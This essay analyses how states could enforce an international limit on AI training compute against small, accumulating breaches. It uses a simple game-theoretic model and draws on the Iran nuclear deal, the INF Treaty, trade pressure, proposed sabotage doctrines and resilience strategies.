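Small breaches are harder to answer once they have added up, because the victim then has to rely on what Schelling called compellence instead of deterrence. A state deters by making a threat and waiting, which leaves the first move to the other side. To compel, it must act first, keep up the pressure until the other side gives way, and make clear how far back the other side has to go. A threat to race might deter a breach that has not happened. Once the cheater has its model, racing would have to compel it to give the model up, and the victim would not know when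 to stop.

A victim that responds late may also lose its lead, because in Gan's model the time a follower needs to catch up shrinks as the pause goes on. After a year of compliance, it has fallen from 12 months to 8.61. Inspectors who took ten months to find a secret advance would be in time at the start of the pause, but a year into it the follower would already be ahead. Gan calculates that even if nobody has cheated, the agreement stops being workable after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months.

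Gan's game has no partial breaches, so it doesn't cover a follower that cheats in small steps. It seems, though, that such a follower would start its final dash from closer behind, leaving the leader less time than Gan's figures allow. A victim that waited until month 10 to race, because the downsides of racing would be the same then, might gain less by it.

### How much time a breach buys

Breaches are easier to judge when expressed as time. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year. A developer that trains with b times the limit then gets an ability today that a compliant developer, training at the limit, could reach only after ln b / ln g years. Barnett's range for g is 3 to 60, so a run at twice the limit gives a head start of about two to eight months.

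| Size of the training run | Head start if g = 3 | Head start if g = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% over the limit | 32 days | 8.5 days |
| 50% over the limit | 135 days | 36 days |
| Twice the limit | 230 days | 62 days |
| Ten times the limit | 2.1 years | 205 days |

Few governments would begin a race over a head start of one to five weeks, but head starts add up. If a cheater makes each run a tenth larger than the last, the eighth run is 2.1 times the limit, though no run looked much worse than the one before. By then the head start has grown to about 250 days at the slow rate, or 68 at the fast one.

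One more assumption ties these figures to the model's x. If a full breach lasting a year were equivalent to exactly a year's progress in methods, x* = 0.5 would be equivalent to six months' progress. Gaining that much would take a run 1.7 times the limit at the slow rate and 7.7 times the limit at the fast rate. Both multiples are probably too low, because a real racer would also be using more computing power every year. Even so, two governments that agreed on the exact size of a forbidden run could disagree widely about how serious it was.

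This assumes that methods keep improving at their past pace. A training limit would probably come with research restrictions to slow that improvement and keep it from eroding the limit, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) recommends. Slower progress would also make the lead from each breach last longer, because the complying side would take longer to catch up. If research restrictions held the yearly gain to a factor of 1.2, a training run 10% over the limit would give a lead of about six months, and a run at twice the limit nearly four years. If progress stopped, the complying side could never catch up without breaking the rules itself.

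They would also make secret research more valuable. If everyone else made no progress, one year of hidden progress at past rates would be worth as much as a run at 3 to 60 times the limit.

Research can also advance in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress. They worry that such jumps might come with very little warning, whereas steady progress would give plenty of signs that an agreement was becoming unstable. A victim that had added up every known breach could find that one discovery had carried its rival past x*.

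How much the first steps matter also depends on where the ceiling is. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A run 10% over their ceiling would therefore use little more than a quarter of the computation behind a model that people could keep using, so the cheater might gain nothing.

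That margin would shrink if methods kept improving. If they improved threefold a year, a training run exactly at the ceiling would match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. Until then, a low ceiling would make early violations fairly harmless. The other party would therefore have a defensible reason to ignore them, but doing so would set a precedent.

### Doubt about what happened

Now suppose the victim is no longer certain what its rival did. It has found signs of a breach of size x and believes they are right with probability c. If it races, it loses 200 whether or not the signs are right. If it tolerates the breach, it loses 400x if the breach is real and nothing if it is not, so its expected loss is 400cx. The victim will therefore race only over apparent breaches larger than x*/c. If it is 80 per cent sure, it will tolerate apparent breaches of up to 0.63. If it is only 50 per cent sure,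 it will not race even over an apparent full breach.

A victim also counts breaches more slowly when it doubts the reports. If it receives a report of a new 0.05 step every month, and each report is as likely to be false as true, it should add 0.025 a month to its total. The total reaches 0.5 only in month 20, by which time a cheater that really took every step has reached a full breach.

Many small steps might go unreported. At the level of monitoring that Gan finds just enough to deter a secret advance, inspectors would take about 31 months on average to find such an advance. At that rate of discovery, a cheater who took small steps for ten months would have a 73 per cent chance of going unreported. Small steps are presumably harder to find than the full-speed advance in Gan's game, so the true chance would be higher.

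In *Part III* of a study of tamper-resistant controls on AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) are more hopeful about verification. They argue that it can make an agreement stable even though either side could leave at any time, because a side that detects cheating can leave at once too, giving the cheater little head start. In their model, a state can only cooperate or race, which they acknowledge is a limitation. The argument is convincing for an obvious violation, but it applies much less well to one that a government could pass off as an honest loss or mistake. Aarne and Petrie accept that states would need some way to rebuild confidence after such an incident.

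Vague rules produce similar doubt even when both sides agree on the facts. Scher and colleagues want to prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence but permit narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Somebody would have to decide whether a better way to train driving software is also a better way to train other AI systems, and the laboratory's own government could usually argue that the research was allowed.

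The hardware rule is much more precise, since it forbids keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a standard AI chip) together outside a monitored site. Keeping 17 would clearly break the rule, but nobody would start an AI race over one extra chip. A precise limit makes it clear whether a breach has occurred, but it doesn't make the victim any more willing to respond.

Uncertain detection does help the victim in one way. If a government believes that its inspectors find only one step in five, discovering a single step of 0.05 suggests total cheating of about 0.25, and discovering two is enough to reach x*. A cheater that expected its rival to reason this way would be more careful. But the rival would need to trust its estimate of how much it was missing, and explain to its own public why two slightly oversized training runs justified a race.

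### Iran and the 2015 nuclear deal

The best-documented case of a state exceeding the limits of an arms agreement in steps is Iran after July 2019. (Russia's breach of the INF Treaty, a 1987 ban on certain land-based missiles, also went without a decisive answer for years.) In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. It could enrich uranium to a purity of at most 3.67 per cent, which is enough for power reactors, whereas a weapon needs about 90 per cent. It could keep up to 300 kg of enriched uranium as a gas compound, which contains 202.8 kg of uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checked both limits.

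The main punishment in the deal was "snapback". If Iran seriously broke the terms, the other parties could bring back the UN sanctions that the Security Council had ended when the deal took effect. The sanctions would all return together, so snapback, like a return to racing, had no milder version for a milder breach.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran first exceeded a limit more than a year later, on 1 July 2019, when its stock of enriched uranium passed 300 kg after it had quadrupled its rate of production, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Timeline*. Iran raised its enrichment level a week later. The Jerusalem Post reported that Iran said it would breach the limits "one by one" in reaction to the American withdrawal.

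| Date | Highest enrichment | Stock of enriched uranium | Response of Britain, France and Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the deal | 3.67% | 202.8 kg | |
| End of August 2019 | 4.5% | 241.6 kg | The EU warns that further breaches could make them start to withdraw |
| January 2021 | 20% | Includes 17 kg at 20% | A joint statement of deep concern about work on uranium metal |
| April 2021 | 60% | Production at 60% begins | Talks on reviving the deal |
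| June 2025 | 60% | 440.9 kg at 60% and 8,599.6 kg at lower levels | Snapback, begun in August |

Iran's early breaches were modest. In August 2019 its stock of enriched uranium was 19 per cent over the limit and, as The Jerusalem Post noted, still far below the many tonnes it had held before the deal. By June 2025 the stock was about 45 times the limit, and much of the danger came from the small part enriched to 60 per cent. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, estimates that enriching uranium to that level takes 99 per cent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. The head of the IAEA said the 440.9 kg at this level could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

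Throughout this period, the time available to respond was shrinking. Experts measure it as breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. USIP reports that estimates fell from a year in 2015 to about three months in 2021. In March 2023 the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff put it at 10 to 15 days, though Iran would still have needed several more months to make a weapon. Iran had also stopped the extra monitoring that the deal required in February 2021, so inspectors had less information while breakout time was falling.

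The three European governments protested most of these steps. In November 2019 they said they were ready to "consider" all the deal's mechanisms, including its dispute process, according to USIP. They began snapback on 28 August 2025, more than six years after the first breach. Al-Monitor's *UK, France, Germany trigger snapback sanctions on Iran* (2025) describes the letter in which they told the Security Council that Iran was in "significant" breach. The UN sanctions returned on 28 September.

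Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its separate duty to account for nuclear material. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, the Europeans then went ahead with snapback because Iran would not hold direct talks with Washington, resume full cooperation or clarify what had happened to its near-weapons-grade uranium. Their power to use snapback was also due to expire in October.

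The sanctions did not bring Iran back within the limits. They froze Iranian assets abroad, stopped arms deals and penalised work on ballistic missiles. Iran responded by halting an inspections agreement it had signed in Cairo a few weeks earlier. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026)). As of mid-November, inspectors still could not say where the enriched uranium was or what condition it was in (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026)).

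It is hard to say how much of this the sanctions caused, since the bombing had already ended most cooperation. But the European governments left an all-or-nothing penalty unused while the breach grew from a fifth over one limit to many times over it. They had a plausible reason to hold back at each stage, because snapback would have destroyed what remained of the deal, including some of the inspections, to punish a step only a little worse than the last. By the summer of 2025, so little of the deal remained that snapback could do little further damage to it.

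Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, denied that Iran was violating the deal. As USIP summarises his argument, Iran had the right to stop performing some commitments because it had exhausted every other way of making the United States and the Europeans honour theirs. In July 2019 a spokesman said the steps "could be reversed" if Europe delivered, USIP reports. On this account, Iran was answering another party's breach in measured stages, and doing it openly because it wanted the Europeans to respond.

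The American withdrawal limits what the case can show about slicing. European governments may have held back partly because they thought Iran had a legitimate grievance, or because they hoped a new American president would rejoin. American sanctions were already severe, so the threat of restoring UN sanctions through snapback had less force than intended. If a state breached an AI agreement that its rival had fully kept, the response might come sooner. But the cheater might soon find some failure by its rival that it could claim to be responding to.

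Iran was also weak enough for its enemies to bomb, and Israel finally attacked its enrichment plants in June 2025. If the United States or China attacked the other's data centres, it would risk nuclear war.

Iran was also an easier case than AI would be because inspectors could weigh its uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, and governments had a common measure, breakout time, for judging each step. For AI, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open research question how long a state would need to get from a given starting point to a given level of capability.

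Iran's breaches were also physically reversible. It had given up tonnes of enriched uranium under the 2015 deal, and inspectors could confirm what remained. For years after July 2019, Iran could have given up its uranium again under the same kind of checks. The uranium has come to resemble a trained model only since the bombing, because Iran could now announce that all 440.9 kg was gone and inspectors would have no way to check.

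## Answers to a breach that stop short of racing

The victim in the worked model had only one punishment, and it was very large, as snapback was for the Europeans. If it had smaller punishments, it might respond to breaches that it would never start a race over.

### Iklé's question and flexible response

In January 1961, while the great powers were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Most of the argument over the ban was about whether anyone could detect a secret test. Iklé replied that "detecting violations is not enough", because a state that expects to avoid or absorb the penalty has little reason to fear inspection.

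Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the research organisation RAND, listed four possible consequences of a detected violation. World opinion might turn against the violator. The injured country might respond politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or take military measures that go further.

According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé thought world opinion was impotent because "memory is so short". He also doubted that political and economic sanctions would work without military ones, and expected an injured government to tire of them once it had more promising policies to protect.

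Restoring the earlier situation would deter cheating only weakly. A cheater who escapes detection is ahead, and one who is caught is no worse off than if there had been no agreement. Iklé summed up this attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He therefore wanted injured states to treat a violation as evidence of hostile intentions and build up their forces beyond what they would have had without the treaty. This would require what he called a double sacrifice, spending more on defence and risking a fiercer arms competition, and he doubted that they would do it.

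For an AI agreement, Iklé's preferred punishment is close to a return to racing. In 1961, fiercer arms competition would have cost a lot of money and added some risk of war, but governments were already living with both. Signatories of a limit on AI training would fear fiercer competition much more. The milder measure that Iklé thought too weak may therefore be worth reconsidering.

Nuclear strategists were moving in a similar direction. The Kennedy administration, which took office the month Iklé's article appeared, replaced Massive Retaliation with flexible response, and NATO formally adopted a version in 1967. NATO would first try to stop an attack at the level of force the attacker had chosen. If that failed, it could escalate deliberately, with a general nuclear strike as the last resort. Schelling likewise argued for a broad range of forces that would not have to "go off like a match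 in a fireworks factory".

A president's threat to retaliate is easier to believe when there are options between surrender and suicide. But some European allies worried that planning for a limited war would make one look more acceptable to both superpowers. Any smaller punishment makes a response more likely, but also leads the aggressor to expect that the response may be small.

### Matching a breach

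Matching a breach means exceeding one's own limit by the same amount. If one state trains a model with a tenth more computing power than the agreement allows, the other does the same. The following calculation extends the illustrative model and does not come from a published source.

When both sides breach by x, neither gains on the other. Both face more danger, though. A full race adds r to the probability of catastrophe, so if the danger grows in proportion to the breach, two matched breaches of size x add rx. Matching therefore costs the victim

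rxL

Tolerating the breach costs Vx + qxL. The size of the breach appears in every term, so it cancels, and matching is cheaper than tolerating whenever

V > (r − q)L

If this holds, the victim would rather match any breach, however small, than tolerate it, because the victim now loses less by responding to a smaller one.

With V = 300, L = 1,000, q = 0.1 and r = 0.2, the victim of a 0.1 breach loses 40 if it does nothing, 20 if it matches the breach and 200 if it races. Matching turns the cheater's gain of 20 into a loss of 20, because the cheater no longer has a lead and now faces the risk from two breaches. The table also includes a harsher answer, in which the victim's breach is twice the size of the cheater's. The last column shows how likely each answer must be to cancel the cheater's gain.

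| Answer to a breach of 0.1 | Cost to the victim | Result for the cheater | Chance that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerate it | 40 | +20 | |
| Match it | 20 | −20 | 50% |
| Answer with a breach of 0.2 | 0 | −60 | 25% |
| Race | 200 | −200 | 9% |

The last column illustrates Iklé's complaint about restorative measures. If the cheater were sure of the response, a race would be a far stronger deterrent than matching. Matching deters only if the cheater thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the victim will find the breach and respond. An agreement enforced by matching would therefore need much better inspections than one backed by a believable threat to race.

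How good inspections must be to deter a cheater depends on how much the cheater fears AI. If its own L were 500, deterring it would take a 71 per cent chance of matching. If it had no fear of AI, matching would only cancel its lead, and Iklé's "tails we're even" would be exactly right. Roberts reports that Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and the same is true of matching.

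Matching a breach offers a natural place to stop because it leaves neither side behind. Answering with twice the breach looks attractive to the victim, which gains 30 from being 0.1 ahead and loses 30 from the extra danger. But the original cheater is now 0.1 behind and has as good a reason to respond as the victim had. If each side doubled the other's last breach, the sequence would run 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, and the next step would be a race. Nitze feared this escalation with nuclear weapons.

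Matching also works better than racing when the victim is unsure whether a breach has occurred. If the victim puts the probability of a breach of size x at c, the expected loss from doing nothing is 400cx. The loss from matching is 200x, assuming that if the victim is mistaken, its rival will match the victim's own breach. Size cancels again, so matching is better than doing nothing whenever the victim is more than 50 per cent sure.

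Mistakes would still accumulate, because every false alarm would move both states a little further from the limit and nothing in the rule would bring them back. They could agree to return, since both would be better off. Returning would not reward the cheater much, because matching would already have erased its lead, although the cheater would keep whatever it had learned in the meantime.

Some breaches have no obvious matching response. A victim can copy an oversized training run or bring idle chips back into use, but it can't copy a discovery its rival keeps secret. If the victim knew that the rival's new method was equivalent to tripling its computing power, it could train a model three times as large as the limit allowed. But it probably wouldn't know that, and the rival could respond by using the better method on an equally large model.

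### When matching is too dangerous

Matching can also be too dangerous to carry out. If r rises to 0.4 and L to 2,000, the victim loses 80 by matching a breach of 0.1 and 50 by tolerating it, so it lets the breach pass. A threat to match would then be no more credible than a threat to race, though the extra loss from carrying it out would be much smaller.

| Added danger from a race (r) | Loss from a catastrophe (L) | Cost of tolerating a breach of 0.1 | Cost of matching it | Cost of racing |
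|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 50 | 40 | 400 |
| 0.4 | 500 | 35 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 400 |
| 0.4 | 2,000 | 50 | 80 | 800 |

The victim does better by matching a breach than by tolerating it if L is below V / (r − q). It would answer a full breach by racing only below the same threshold, because matching a full breach means racing. So if the victim would race in response to a large enough breach, the option to match means that no smaller breach goes unanswered. If it would tolerate even a full breach, matching makes no difference.

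This assumes that the danger of two matched breaches grows in proportion to their size. That may overstate the danger of small breaches, because two training runs that each exceed the limit by a tenth might put little pressure on rivals to cut safety work.

Suppose instead that each side's breach adds its own danger, as before, and the extra danger from rivalry grows with the product of the two breaches. At L = 2,000, the victim would then lose 44 by matching a breach of 0.1, slightly less than the 50 it would lose by tolerating it. It would match any breach below 0.25 but tolerate a sudden larger one, which is the reverse of the paradox. It matters a good deal which assumption is closer to the truth, but nobody has data that could distinguish them.

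### The INF Treaty

The breakdown of the INF Treaty is the nearest thing to a test of matching between two nuclear powers. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. In 2014 the US State Department declared that Russia was in violation, and it repeated the finding in each annual report through 2017, according to Russia Matters, a Harvard project on US–Russian relations. The weapon at issue was a new cruise missile, which Russia later deployed. Russia denied the violation and accused the United States of its own breaches.

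For about three years the United States did little except protest and press Russia in private. In late 2017 it announced research on a ground-launched missile of its own. The treaty permitted such research as long as nobody produced or flight-tested the missile. In February 2019 Washington gave notice that it was leaving, and the treaty ended that August. Less than three weeks later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 km.

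The United States never matched Russia's breach while the treaty was in force. It went straight from missile research to ending the treaty. The research was a sensible first step because it was cheap and lawful and shortened the time the United States would need to build a missile, but it did not persuade Russia to give up its own.

The United States had less military need for the forbidden missile because its ships and aircraft could already reach the same targets. It would also have needed European allies to host the missile. And China, which had never joined the treaty, had built many missiles of this type, which gave Washington a reason to leave that had nothing to do with punishing Russia. So the case shows that a country may not match a breach, but it is weaker evidence of whether matching would have worked.

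Roberts describes a clearer example of a victim of cheating that did not want the banned weapon itself. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and he saw no chance that it would rebuild its arsenal in response to Russia's violations of the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States expected other means to work better. A government that thought any AI model above the limit was dangerous, even one built by its own laboratories, would be in a similar position. In the formal model, (r − q)L would exceed V for that government.

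The INF case also suggests that when a treaty does not provide for matching, a victim that matches a breach must either break the treaty itself or suspend part of it, and its rival can then call it the violator. An AI agreement could avoid this by stating that if inspectors confirm that one side's run was 10 per cent over the limit, the other side may do one run that is also 10 per cent over. The victim could then respond without abandoning the whole agreement. This would not settle disputes about the facts. Russia, for example, never accepted the American account of its missile.

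### Trade pressure

A victim that is afraid to match a breach could punish the cheater in some other area. The United States did this over the Krasnoyarsk radar, one of the four cases in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a study by the American defence think tank NIPP. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was building the radar in a part of Siberia where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow it. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviet radar came down, rather than building an illegal one of its own. In 1989 Moscow agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar.

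Mikhail Gorbachev had by then changed Soviet foreign policy almost completely, so the pressure may have contributed little to the outcome. Roberts found few cases of a state returning to compliance without a change of regime.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten throttling to bring China to a mutual deal. Throttling means restricting the supply of something a rival depends on, and for AI the obvious choice is advanced chips. Using it to punish a breach goes beyond their proposal, but it is a natural extension, because if China broke the deal, the United States could reimpose the restrictions it had lifted as part of it.

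Trade pressure is attractive because it adds nothing to the danger of an AI catastrophe, so a government with an L of 2,000 can impose it as calmly as one with an L of 500. A government can also match the pressure to the size of the breach. In January 2026, the Commerce Department allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China up to half the volume of domestic sales, with a 25 per cent tariff on each shipment (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). A cap like that could fall from 50 per cent to 45 after a small breach and to zero after a large one.

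Unlike matching, trade pressure does not restore the victim's position. It helps the victim only if it makes the cheater stop or discourages the next breach. Suppose a trade measure has a 50% chance of ending a breach of 0.1. With the original numbers, the measure would be worth up to 20 to the victim, half of the 40 it would lose if the breach continued. In the case where matching was too dangerous (r = 0.4, L = 2,000), the measure would be worth up to 25. To persuade the cheater to stop, the measure must hurt it more than the breach benefits it. That benefit is 20 in the first case and only 10 in the second.

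Those thresholds are low, but China can retaliate. Its controls on exports of rare earths, metals that the United States needs for missiles and drones, led to a truce in 2025. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has since held off from new export controls or sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage for fear of upsetting the truce. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports similar caution about chip smuggling in Southeast Asia and Chinese companies that copied American models through distillation.

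The stability–instability paradox seems to recur in trade. The United States and China both fear a full trade war, so each can commit offences that the other would find expensive to punish, and Washington has let several pass. Its restraint comes from fear of losing rare earths and has little to do with AI. If trade pressure were the main answer to breaches of a training limit, which breaches went unanswered would depend on the state of the trade truce.

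Some evidence suggests that Washington can still act in small steps. In November 2026, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, his administration issued a rule against overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and required licences for chip exports to five more countries. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the rule as designed to tighten weak controls without antagonising China too much. The rule followed a public scandal over chips reaching China illegally, so domestic anger may explain it better than any policy of measured punishment.

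Small steps can still go wrong. In Trivium China Podcast's *Nobody Knows Where the Line Is, and That's the Problem*, Evan Medeiros, a former White House official for Asia, calls the US–China relationship an unstable equilibrium. The hosts say that the two countries spent the summer of 2026 testing each other's limits and that neither knows where the breaking point is. They add that China prefers to press on supplies that matter to American national security, so even a modest American measure could bring a painful reply. Trade retaliation also has no equivalent of an equal breach, which would let both sides see when they were even.

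Chip restrictions also hurt the country that imposes them, and they become less useful over time. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) argue in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* that the present controls let key technology leak to China and weaken American companies' incentive to invest. According to NDTV, Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying H200s so that they will use Chinese chips. As those companies learn to do without American chips, a threat to withhold them matters less. New restrictions also wouldn't affect the chips already in China, which a cheater would be using.

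A president might be tempted to waive the penalty, but a legislature more hostile to China could make the threat firmer. Congress might do this by passing the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would give it 30 days to review and possibly block each export licence for advanced chips.

Another advantage of trade pressure is that both sides could use it. American data centres rely on many Chinese components, so Beijing could answer an American breach by slowing their delivery. An agreement needs both sides to have such a response, because the state with the most computing power may be the best placed to cheat.

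### Sabotage

Unlike the other answers, which leave the forbidden model in the cheater's hands, sabotage might stop the cheater from finishing it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence by sabotage that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under it, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect rivals to sabotage the project, first perhaps by covertly degrading its training runs and in the end by physically attacking its data centres. They think this already describes the AI powers' situation. To keep it stable, they recommend clearly communicated escalation ladders, data centres built far from cities, and openness about what happens inside them.

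MAIM is meant to deter bids for dominance, and a training run 10 percent over the limit is not one. If rivals reserved sabotage for projects that threatened their survival, a state could commit smaller breaches with little fear of attack, much as Snyder thought nuclear deterrence might make a conventional war in Europe safer to start. The lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder could be used against small breaches, but someone would have to decide in advance which breaches justified which attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining such thresholds among the open-ended problems that technical work alone cannot solve.

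In the model, the victim can weigh sabotage against the risk that it starts a war. Suppose a covert operation could undo a breach completely and had no other drawback, and that a war would be as bad as an AI catastrophe, a loss of L = 1,000. The victim loses 40 if it does nothing about a breach of 0.1, so sabotage would be worth trying if the chance of war were below 4 per cent. If the victim could limit its loss to 20 by matching the breach, the threshold would be 2 per cent. After a full breach, when its best alternative is a race in which it loses 200, it would accept a risk of up to 20 per cent.

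Covert sabotage of a single training run suspected of exceeding the agreed limit might meet that standard. A corrupted file can look like an ordinary failure, and a government would find it hard to complain publicly about losing a model it had promised not to train. But if the run was actually allowed, the saboteur would have attacked a rival that was complying with the agreement.

Michael Mazarr, a RAND analyst, made the best-known case against MAIM with two colleagues and repeats it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked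 could also prevent the attack. Both sides would be watching for a moment that neither could recognise, and the three warn that this might produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Some of these objections are weaker against small breaches, because a saboteur would have to disrupt only one run in one data centre and the cheater would not be about to acquire superintelligence. The objection about intelligence-gathering gets stronger, because a slightly oversized run is much harder to detect from outside than a vast project. An agreement that provided for inspections would help, but a state would be reluctant to let inspectors in if it expected its rival to use their reports to choose targets.

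### Resilience

Mazarr would rather make a breach matter less. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, so that no single advance gives one country complete dominance. Under his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and each would gather better intelligence on the other's progress. The United States would also keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind, and would prepare its society to withstand AI-enabled attacks and accidents.

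Gan finds that a pause agreement between equally capable countries holds only if a state that broke it would need a long lead to gain a decisive advantage. If Mazarr is right that progress is gradual, that condition is easier to meet, and a rival's small head start is less alarming. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, neither resilience nor a pause between equals would offer much reassurance.

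Resilience would lower both main numbers in the model. Protection against a rival that is ahead would lower V, and protection against AI disasters would lower L. These reductions have opposite effects on how much cheating goes unanswered, so the table shows them separately, with q = 0.1 and r = 0.2.

| Effect of resilience | V | L | Largest breach not worth racing over | Cheater's gain from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
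| None | 300 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Falling behind matters half as much | 150 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 40 |
| A catastrophe would be half as bad | 300 | 500 | 0.29 | 71 |
| Both | 150 | 500 | 0.50 | 50 |

In every row the cheater has less to gain. If resilience reduced V to 100 at L = 1,000, the cheater would not benefit from cheating, even though the victim could not credibly threaten to race. Resilience also adds no danger for the victim and gives the rival no reason to escalate. It costs money and takes years, so a government would have to begin long before the breach.

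Resilience measures such as better hospitals and power grids might reduce the harm if a hostile group used a powerful model to launch cyberattacks or start epidemics. They would do much less against a system that nobody could control, which is what advocates of a training limit fear most.

Mazarr is not proposing a training limit, and his proposal also conflicts with one. He suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure so that no one can destroy it in a first strike, but a training limit depends on concentrating chips in known places where inspectors can monitor them. And a promise to keep investing in AI so as not to fall behind is hard to reconcile with a ceiling on how far either side may go. A state could still harden its data centres and protect its infrastructure under a limit, but it could not hide its chips.

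### Would worried leaders enforce a limit?

Barnett claims that leaders worried enough about AI to accept limits would also enforce them, but this is more plausible for some kinds of enforcement than others. Fear of AI should make a government more willing to inspect a dangerous project, sabotage it or cut off its chips, because these measures slow it down. Matching the breach, like racing, adds to the danger, so fear should make a government less willing to do it. If matching were the only response an agreement offered, the states that fear AI least would be the most willing to enforce it.

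A government's other priorities also affect how it responds to a breach. Washington was angry about Chinese hacking but still chose the trade truce. Roberts noticed something similar among the members of multilateral treaties. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in making North Korea comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian states showed little interest in making Iraq comply, because the cheating did not threaten them directly. A small breach of a training limit would directly threaten almost nobody, so a victim that wanted allies to join in sanctions might have to act alone.

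The record on military force is worse for the claim. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Although it was worried and China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, the United States held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. States that did suffer such attacks, such as Iraq in 1981, were much weaker than their attackers. Neither the United States nor China would be that much weaker than the other today.

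Worry can also lead states to punish a violation on bad evidence. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. Roberts had warned two years earlier that many allies already considered American evidence of violations unreliable, partly because of a failed accusation in the 1980s that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia. He also said some allies found it easier to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing anyone. A cheater in an AI agreement could count on some states to doubt the evidence and on others to dispute it to avoid having to act.

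Barnett's argument also assumes that leaders stay as worried as they were when they signed. A training limit that worked would prevent the kind of accidents that had frightened them, and after some quiet years a breach might look like a technicality. New leaders might never have been frightened. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) warns that if nobody works out enforcement mechanisms for slowing AI now, policymakers will adopt flawed ones later. Scher and colleagues, who worked out an agreement in detail, rely on enforcement where verification falls short and concede that its success is hard to predict.

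One remedy would be to agree on responses to small breaches while the fear is fresh, leaving officials as little discretion as possible later. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union referred complaints about their strategic arms treaties to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission. Such a body can separate honest mistakes from cheating, but it can also hide the cheating. One American defence secretary called the commission a "diplomatic carpet" for sweeping Soviet violations under. A rule that automatically raised the victim's ceiling once inspectors confirmed a breach would make violations harder to hide, as long as the inspectors could agree on what they had found.
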